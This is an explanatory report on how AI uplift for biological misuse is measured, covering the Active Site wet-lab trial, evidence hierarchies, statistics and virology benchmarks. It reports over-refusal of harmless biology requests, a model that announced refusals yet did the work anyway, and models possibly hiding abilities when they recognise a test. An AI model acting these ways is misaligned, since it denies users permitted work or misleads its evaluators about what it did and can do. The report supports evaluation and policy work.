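# Evidence for AI hazards that cannot be demonstrated without causing them

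## Why must some AI hazards be judged without a demonstration?

General-purpose AI models are programs that answer scientific questions, write software and, when they run as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and a few governments have begun to require some of this testing. Ordinary safety testing often reproduces the danger on a small scale, as when a car maker drives a car into a wall. Some AI hazards can't be tested this way because the demonstration would be a catastrophe or a serious crime, so anyone judging them has to rely on indirect evidence.

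Some AI hazards may not be tested directly because the test could cause the harm. For example, a person with no scientific training could try to make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help at every step. A direct test would be to recruit a few hundred novices, give half of them the model, and count how many produce the pathogen. A model could also attack computer networks by itself, finding weaknesses and exploiting them. Testing that directly would mean letting the model attack a working power grid to see whether it causes a blackout.

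### What law and ethics rule out

The first obstacle to the biological experiment is the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, says that the first article commits states "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. National laws apply the ban to individuals. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, anyone who possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon faces up to life in prison. Someone who knowingly holds an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies faces up to ten years.

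Both offences leave room for "bona fide research", so a scientist could argue that measuring the danger of an AI model is a protective purpose, but few would risk prosecution to test that argument. *The Economist*, in *Bio hazards* (2026), judged that developing components of a weapon to show what AI makes possible would probably violate the Convention. It also described a Microsoft team that designed modified genetic sequences on a computer in 2025 but never made any to see whether they worked. Advisers had warned the team that making them might look like "pursuing the development of bioweapons".

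The study would raise ethical problems even if a lawyer approved it. Participants could infect themselves and then other people, and a successful trial would produce a working method. Even writing up the study would be questionable, because the report could be an "information hazard", the term researchers use for information that may do harm when shared.

Attacks on computer networks can sometimes be demonstrated legally. Breaking into a system without permission is a crime in most countries, but an owner can give permission, and security firms are paid to attack their clients' systems. However, the operator of a power grid cannot consent on behalf of the hospitals it supplies, and a model that acts by itself may not stop at the edge of the network whose owner agreed to the test. Testers therefore build closed copies, but it may be unclear how closely a copy resembles the real system.

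### Why waiting for an incident is a poor substitute

Studying the crime after somebody commits it would provide evidence, but with a contagious pathogen, conclusive evidence would include deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI abilities change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to severe harm.

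Even then the data might not be conclusive. In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, Jasper Götting expects that the first offenders will probably be people who could almost have managed a biological attack without AI and got a little extra help from it, rather than complete novices. Investigators would have to show that this help was decisive, which means showing what the attacker would have achieved without it. The inquiries into the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and into Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, took years, even though neither had to determine how much a chatbot had contributed.

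Cyberattacks are common enough to leave a record, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in them. But a rise in reported attacks could come from AI, better detection or something unrelated, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that incident reports rarely allow a confident attribution.

### The terms of indirect evidence

Most of the argument turns on a few terms. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. If 10 people in 100 complete a laboratory procedure with the internet alone, and 30 in 100 complete it when they also have the model, the model has tripled their success rate. An *uplift study* is an experiment that makes this comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio as the standard measure:

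U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

A value of 1 means no uplift. If people without AI cannot do the task, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has given someone a wholly new ability. The ratio is easy to understand, but it does not show the baseline success rate. U is 5 whether success rises from 10% to 50% or from one in 100,000 to five in 100,000. An infinite value is also unreliable in a small study, since a control group of ten people may have no successes by chance.

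Organisations define "uplift" differently, so two reports of it may describe different quantities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, while Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) applied the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

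A *proxy task* is a harmless task that researchers test in place of a dangerous one because they think it needs the same skills. For example, growing a low-risk bacterium can stand in for growing a dangerous one. The weak point is the assumption that the skills are the same. Researchers can check whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on another, but they cannot check whether it predicts performance on the dangerous task.

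A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's biological threshold, which a model reaches if it gives "material uplift" sufficient for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The developer planned to measure this with uplift studies but never defined how much uplift is material. A trial could therefore measure uplift precisely and still not show whether the model had reached the threshold.

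*Expert elicitation* is a structured way to collect and combine experts' estimates of something nobody can measure directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an example, which has a precedent in the nuclear power industry. Researchers split a scenario of harm into parts and ask experts how AI at a given level of ability would change each part. The experts investigate and discuss, then each gives a best guess with a range around it, and the researchers combine the answers.

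*Rule-out evidence* indicates that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as when it fails basic questions about handling viruses even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance. *Rule-in evidence* indicates that the model has one, as when novices with the model complete a demanding proxy task far more often than novices without it. Many real results fall between the two. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant biological threshold, but it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence, and it added the stronger safeguards. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that year, calling this a "precautionary approach".

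### SecureBio's ranking of the evidence

Götting arranges the evidence on biological risk in four levels, from the cheapest to the most convincing. The lowest level is theoretical argument, which includes expert interviews, forecasting exercises, and reasoning from the failures of past weapons programmes. Götting says this kind of argument brought him and many others into the field, but it does not persuade sceptics or people who need a firm basis for a consequential decision.

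The next source of evidence is tests of the model alone, called "evals", which range from multiple-choice biology exams to long research tasks in a simulated laboratory. Building one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on each new model costs a fraction of that. Götting acknowledges that evals have defects that can bias scores in either direction. Scores are too high if the answers have leaked into the training data, and too low if testers give the model poor tools or instructions, or if the model recognises the test and hides what it can do. A company that faces burdensome duties above a certain score also has a reason to keep the score down. A more basic problem is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A good mark in textbook virology may be weak evidence that a model can coach somebody through real laboratory work.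 The most realistic tests are also the most sensitive, so their makers keep them private and outsiders cannot examine them.

The third level is the real-world uplift study, with human participants in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people handle real biological material. Götting considers this the most convincing evidence short of an actual incident. A study large enough to trust costs millions of dollars, and he thinks researchers might manage one a year. If the task is too hard, the trial is too short, or the control group also has access to AI, the study may miss a real risk, and readers may conclude that there is none. Results also go out of date quickly. According to *Bio hazards*, four new models with better biological abilities came out in the six months that the non-profit Active Site took to publish its trial of 153 novices. Götting suggests recording in detail where a model helped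 or failed the participants, then looking for cheap tests that track the same successes and failures and could be rerun on every new model.

Incidents and near-misses are at the top. Their cost is the harm itself, and their weakness is the difficulty of proving what AI contributed.

That weakness is a reason to doubt that an attack belongs in first place. An attack would prove that somebody could carry it out, but a randomised trial, which assigns people to the two groups by chance, is much better at showing that the model made the difference. So the order depends partly on what the evidence is meant to show. It also matters that SecureBio builds tests of the second kind, including a widely used one on virology, and that Götting wrote the essay to defend them against critics. His argument from cost still holds, because developers release models every few months and no one can repeat a multi-million-dollar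 trial at that pace.

### Why a miss and a false alarm cost different amounts

A test can clear a dangerous model or flag a safe one. Götting calls the difference in their consequences a "catastrophic asymmetry", and contrasts it with drug approval, where the damage from a wrong decision has limits.

A developer can be right to add safeguards to a model that is probably safe, if missing a danger would be much worse than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss if it is dangerous and the developer does nothing, and C the loss from safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ (C + L). If L is 99 times C, they are worth having whenever p is above 1%.

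However, L is a guess, and a large enough guess justifies any precaution. False alarms also harm people. Stephen Turner's newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* covered a comparison of 19 leading models by Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that sells AI tools to biologists. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of harmless biology requests, up from 33% for its predecessor, but was no better at catching risky ones. Overly broad limits on cyber tools can similarly hold back defenders, because defenders search for the same weaknesses as attackers.

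Uplift studies involve the same trade-off in their statistics. Researchers choose a significance level, which is how often the test will report an effect when there is none, and a power, which is how often it will detect a real effect of a given size. Vaccaro and colleagues want to invert the usual priorities because a miss is worse, and recommend a 5% significance level with at least 95% power. At that minimum, both error rates are 5%, which is stricter about misses than the 80% power common in behavioural science but does not invert the priorities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more weight to avoiding false positives, with a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. A trial that just met the first standard would miss about one real effect in five at this level, instead of one in twenty. Restoring 95% power would take roughly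 50% more participants.

A third group rejects formal hypothesis testing in uplift studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such testing makes no sense because regulators and designers do not face a single go/no-go decision, and that a rich description of how people use the model is worth more. Capability thresholds weaken the first argument, because a developer's safeguards depend on a yes-or-no answer about whether a model has crossed them.

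### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Lawyers distinguish the *burden of proof* from the *standard of proof*, but arguments about AI tend to confuse them. The burden of proof determines who has to prove a claim, and so who loses if nobody can. The standard of proof determines how convincingly they have to prove it. In English-speaking countries, the standard is "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal cases.

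Suppose a model does well on written virology tests, but the only wet-lab trial was too small to be conclusive. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, it must hold the model back or add safeguards. If the government has to show that the model is dangerous, the developer may release it as it is. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. Assigning that burden matters more here than in other fields, where the losing side can run the decisive experiment. Nobody can run it here, so whoever carries the burden under a demanding standard will probably lose.

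People in different jobs can also reasonably want different amounts of proof for the same claim, such as that a model gives novices material help in making a pathogen. A scientist who publishes the claim adds to a literature that others will build on, and can usually wait for a second trial. A regulator has to decide before the model is released, and may accept a modest probability if the safeguard is cheap and easy to withdraw. How low that probability can be is disputed, especially because *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) placed AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence". A judge deciding whether a company must pay damages for a particular injury would need more than a 5% chance that its model was responsible, though that chance might be ample reason for a precaution.

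## What have uplift studies shown?

Novices do much better on written biology problems when they have an AI model. But in the one large trial in a real laboratory, AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work. Both results came out in early 2026 and concern models from mid-2025, so people disagree about whether they still apply.

### How researchers build an uplift study

The laboratory trial is a good example because *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its design in detail. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people recruited in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants came to the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

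An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Random assignment tends to spread motivation, ability and experience evenly across both groups. If participants had chosen their own group, the most motivated might have picked the AI, and their success would have looked like an effect of the model.

The comparison group had the ordinary internet because an attacker without a chatbot would still have search engines and videos. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so the team blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network. It also blocked email and messaging, and let people read discussion forums but not post on them. Four of the 76 admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic,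 Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous biology turned off.

Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The product of one task could not be used in the next, so nobody practised the whole process. Participants received a goal for each task but had to find out how to reach it and which supplies to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

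Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks. Researchers who choose the outcome afterwards can pick whichever measurement happens to show an effect. The team later replaced one statistical test with another and, after the trial ended, lowered the pass mark for one core task because the supplies it had handed out made the original mark unrealistic. It settled both changes before the analysts knew who had been in which group, so it could not have chosen them to favour a result.

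An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the protocol. A separate board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous and authorised publication. Two funders each had a seat on that board but had no authority over the study's design. One of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

### What the 153 novices achieved

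Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task. Its last column is a 95% *confidence interval*, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at that level.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
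| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive, came closest to a clear result. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. But that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out. Testing several tasks also raises the chance that one of them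 looks significant by luck, and the authors did not adjust for this.

Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few quick starters can therefore put their group ahead on a whole series of steps. A statistical model of how far people got gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

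Participants with AI sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models most were not clearly more successful at cell culture, possibly because they asked for more help when they were struggling.

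### Reading the interval

The ratio is unstable because it depends on only nine successes. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial for general readers, also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The confidence interval for the main outcome is therefore wide, and the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

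To get more out of the data, the authors pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. The model treats the tasks as related, so the result on one shifts the estimate for the others, and it allows for some participants being more able than others. For a "typical" task of this kind it gives a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval has a simpler meaning than a confidence interval: if the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% chance of being inside it. (The upper end is the same as for the main outcome, but this is a coincidence.)

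Suppose that 20 in 100 novices could complete such a task with the internet alone. The best estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. A tripling, to 60, is therefore unlikely. A doubling, to 40, is well inside the interval, as are no effect and a modest loss, which could happen if the models led people to try the wrong approaches.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it does not show that there is no risk. The researchers calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for 90% power to detect the effect they expected, but far fewer people succeeded than they had assumed. By the usual formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 250 people in each group for 80% power, and about 440 for the 95% that Vaccaro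 and colleagues recommend.

The trial does not prove uplift either. The pooled model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task, but this includes help too small to matter, and the authors chose the model after the trial. That probability would satisfy a "more likely than not" standard, but it is lower than scientists normally require before they call an effect established.

The trial's results rule out the percentage-point gains that were expected from AI, but not the expected ratios between success rates with and without it. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of about 22 percentage points. A panel of specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, had predicted 12% and 27%, a gain of 15 points. The trial's interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9,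 which excludes both gains. The expected ratios were 2.1 and 2.25, and the trial's interval for the ratio includes both. Experts were wrong about how many novices would succeed, with or without AI, but they may still have been right that AI roughly doubles the number.

The difference matters for policy, because the percentage-point figure is specific to this laboratory and these eight weeks. With more time, more people in both groups would probably have succeeded, and a doubling would then have meant many more successes. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that one of the trial's main uses was to settle how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds a gain of 15 points, readers can compare it with this baseline.

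### Why novices did so much better on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger effect on tasks that need only a computer. Novices answered difficult biology questions and worked on longer coding and design problems, spending up to 13 hours on the most involved ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight task sets had expert scores, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four.

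The study was small, despite its narrow interval. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did all the written tests, some tasks with AI and some without, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. Another 47 people who could program did the longer problems, usually one each. An effect this large is unlikely to be luck, but ten people provide limited evidence about novices in general. The comparison with experts also somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

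The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so a novice who copied a model's answer would have done better than many who thought about it. The ratio of 4.16 therefore partly measures how good the models are at these tests, and it may be weak evidence of what a person learned or could do next.

Both results can hold mainly because laboratory work requires more than a correct answer. On a written test, the participant only has to pass on the model's answer. In the laboratory, the participant has to carry it out by hand over several days, notice when something goes wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the model to diagnose it. Experts had also written the test questions in precise technical language, whereas laboratory novices had to write their own. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful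 follow-up question. The main laboratory outcome also required success on three tasks, so help with two of them did not count if the participant failed the third.

Some of these obstacles will shrink as models improve and others may not, so it is important to know which mattered most. Many people blamed "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that laboratory workers gain from experience and can't easily put into words. If they are right, a better chatbot will not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. They wrote for SecureBio, the non-profit that also published Götting's essay on the hierarchy of evidence, and worked with researchers at RAND.

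They looked at the DNA task, in which the AI group had done slightly worse. Its first step was choosing the right materials from a list, which participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 27 were using wrong ones by their last attempt, and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis had made the manual work look like the obstacle because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones and then used those. The models had often given bad advice at the selection step, especially in reply to poorly written prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most.

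As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the internet group's 18%. This would be real uplift, but less than a doubling on one task. The estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right materials despite poor advice were likely to be more able than the rest, but newer models might also help more with the manual steps. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that tests this with 2026 models.

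Other SecureBio scientists doubt that tacit knowledge is a safeguard at all. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive, a skill people usually learn from a mentor, and this was more than the team had expected. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks in 156 hours of laboratory time, and those tasks were easier than actual misuse would be, because the trial supplied the equipment, simplified some of the work and used a virus that is generally easier to make than influenza.

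### Earlier and smaller studies

The first well-known studies, which RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, tested planning on paper. RAND asked 36 people with varying expertise to plan a biological attack, some with one of two AI models and some with the internet alone. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since the models they tested are several generations old.

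The RAND and OpenAI studies also differed in how they handled refusals. RAND's participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer, so the study may have underestimated what a determined person could get out of them. OpenAI used a research version with fewer restrictions, and most later studies have done the same. Refusals cannot explain the weak result in the Active Site trial, because the filters were off. A trial without safeguards measures what the model can do, and an ordinary user may get less, though how much less is unclear. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

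The first published trial of novices in a laboratory was a 2025 pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make a harmless bacterium produce a precursor of insulin. Some could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the others only the internet. The researchers saw signs that the model helped but no significant difference, which they could hardly have found with ten people. With five people in each group, a result as lopsided as four successes against one would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The pilot was more useful for showing how such a study works in practice. Wrong answers from the model sometimes delayed participants, which Hong and colleagues later saw on a larger scale.

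### Trials with trained biologists

Most public evidence on experienced people comes from AI developers' own trials, and few developers have published any. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. Meta said it had run a trial with novices on its Llama 4 model but gave no results.

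Anthropic has since tested biologists with PhDs and reports the results in *system cards*, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with the internet alone. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a scenario for a biological catastrophe. Biologists with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with the internet alone.

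If the comparison group earns 0.37 of the marks, a perfect score would give a ratio of only 2.7, so a ratio near 2 on this scale can't be compared with the 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues. A single serious mistake can ruin an otherwise sound protocol, so a score of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance of success. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk tests, no one in the virology trial produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophe scenario, the graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

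In the same summary, participants' protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, the strongest model, had the fewest failures, but Opus 4.6 had more than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Either Opus 4.6 was less useful for this task, or differences between the groups of participants are about as large as the differences between models. These comparisons also don't measure uplift, which requires a group without AI.

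Anthropic has made stronger statements about uplift for newer models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model still fell short of the ability it associates with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the next version, Mythos 5.1, and found that a similar conclusion rested mostly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts probe a model for dangerous help. Red-teamers can explore problems that no trial covers, but they have no comparison group to show how far people would have got without the model.

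All of these trials with trained biologists measured written work. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experienced people, which is a serious gap if Götting is right that the first attackers will be people who were nearly capable already. Experts may gain more than novices because they can spot bad advice and ask better questions, or less because they already know more. OpenAI's 2024 results pointed towards larger gains for experts, though not significantly. Righetti explains in his post for METR that trials with experts are hard to run because teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs more oversight because it is closer to something dangerous.

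### Results that go out of date

GPT-5 came out during Hong and colleagues' study, so participants had it for only the last two weeks, and better models had come out by the time the study was published. A developer may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week trial.

The problem mostly affects negative results. A reader of Götting's essay for SecureBio pointed out that if one model gives uplift, its stronger successors presumably do too, and what remains to be tested is whether the safeguards work. A finding of little or no uplift doesn't show that the next model will also give little or none, so the weak laboratory result from 2025 most needs repeating.

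Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from model releases. Companies would still use cheaper tests on each new model, and the trials would check whether those tests can be trusted. He thinks money is a smaller obstacle than people assume. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology test and $2.9 million for another. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. Staffing was the larger obstacle, because the trial took four people more than a year. He accepts that the proposal only works if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards when a worrying result arrives six months after release, which it can't do if it has published the model for anyone to download.

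Those cheaper tests could be the kind Götting has in mind, which track where a model helped or failed the participants in a trial. He calls them "correlates of uplift", after the "correlates of protection", such as antibody levels in the blood, that vaccine researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine works without waiting to see who falls ill. If one model led participants into a common mistake and another helped them avoid it, a good test should show the same difference between the models.

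Rodriguez and colleagues made a start by identifying a step where bad advice stopped people and then testing newer models on it. But establishing a correlate of uplift takes several trials in which uplift varies, so that researchers can see whether test scores vary with it. So far there has been one large laboratory trial, and its result was uncertain. Researchers also can't tell from that trial which models helped more, because participants switched freely among three companies' models. Zhang and colleagues found that mid-2025 models already often scored better than the people using them, yet the laboratory result with models of the same generation was still unclear, so a high test score isn't enough by itself to establish uplift.

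## How well do stand-in tests predict biological misuse?

Developers rely heavily on tests of the model alone to judge biological risk. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight companies' evaluations for the research group Epoch AI. Question sets that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Failing a thorough test can be good evidence that a model lacks a skill, but passing one is much weaker evidence that somebody could do harm with the model, because many other things would also have to be true.

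### From a test score to a claim about danger

If a model outscores specialists on a test of laboratory virology, concluding that it has made a biological attack more likely still takes several steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| From the score to what the model can do on such questions | The testers got the model's best performance, and the answers weren't in its training data |
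| From test questions to real laboratory problems | The questions are a fair sample of the problems that stop people in practice |
| From the model's knowledge to a person's success | The person can ask for the right help, recognise a good answer and carry it out |
| From one task to a finished weapon | Nothing else stops the person, such as a lack of materials or equipment |
| From a possible weapon to a higher risk | Somebody wants to build one and would have failed without the model |

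A simple calculation shows why the later steps matter. Say that a person who wants to make a weapon has a 20% chance of solving the laboratory problems and, separately, a 5% chance of managing everything else. The overall chance is 1%. If a model raises the 20% to 60%, the overall chance triples to 3%. But if the person has no way of getting the materials, the chance is zero with or without the model. The same test score can therefore go with a large increase in risk or with none, depending on what was holding the attacker back. (In practice the steps aren't separate, since a model that helps with laboratory problems may help with the rest too.)

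*AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, an August 2026 document from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), makes the same point in general terms. NTI, an American non-profit, runs this group of testers with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. The group says a claim about risk needs a description of the attacker, the setting and the route to harm, and evidence that the ability in question removes an obstacle on that route or makes the harm worse.

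### What the tests cover and how models score

The oldest of the widely used question sets is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and other fields. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported that experts scored 60% and OpenAI's o1 model about 87%. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz, possibly because WMDP's creators built it to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from models rather than to measure practical skill.

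LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broad test of whether a model would make a useful research assistant. It includes questions on reading figures, handling genetic sequences and planning experiments. For one part, FutureHouse inserted errors into published laboratory procedures and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people make, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

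The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. Its 322 questions are about experiments that have gone wrong, and they often include a picture. Its makers at SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety tried to write questthat nobody could answer by searching the internet. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a 2025 summary, reported that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

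The newer GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to its 2026 system card, but a different team ran that test, so the gap between the two scores may partly reflect differences in set-up. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every expert on all four of SecureBio's question sets, and every earlier model on three of them.

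A model can beat all the experts and still score near 50% because the marking is strict. On SecureBio's multiple-response questions, a model has to select all of the correct answers. If a question has five statements and a model judges each correctly 88% of the time, it will get the whole question right only about 53% of the time. So a score of 52% doesn't mean that half of the model's advice would be wrong.

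The comparison with experts also has limits. SecureBio usually gives each expert only some of the questions. And if specialists average 22% in their own fields, they often disagree with the answer key, so a high score may partly measure agreement with the people who wrote the key. Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group until mid-2026, writes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on supposedly uncontroversial topics.

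A second type of test gives the model a computer and a research task instead of a question. *ABC-Bench* (2026) has three tasks related to assembling viral DNA, including writing code for a laboratory robot. Biologists with PhDs averaged 24%, and leading models matched or beat them. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models did best on well-documented tasks that were mostly programming, and were closer to the experts' level on tasks that needed biological creativity. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested seven agents on specialised biological software. The agents could choose programs and begin to use them, which may lower the expertise a user needs. The team wants others to test whether agents can also design something with those programs.

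Results from agents are harder to interpret because setting up the test involves more choices. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue from their own tests, in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, that decisions about how to define, run, score and document a task change what the result implies about risk, and that testers often leave these decisions unstated.

In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 refused many of the agent tasks, and in some runs it announced a refusal and then did part or all of the work anyway. Testers who count each refusal as zero may understate what the model can do, but if they leave refusals out, they score only the tasks it attempted, which may be the easier or less dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4 had the highest score on SecureBio's test about especially worrying pathogens, but that score covers only the questions it answered, and it refused more than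 90% of them.

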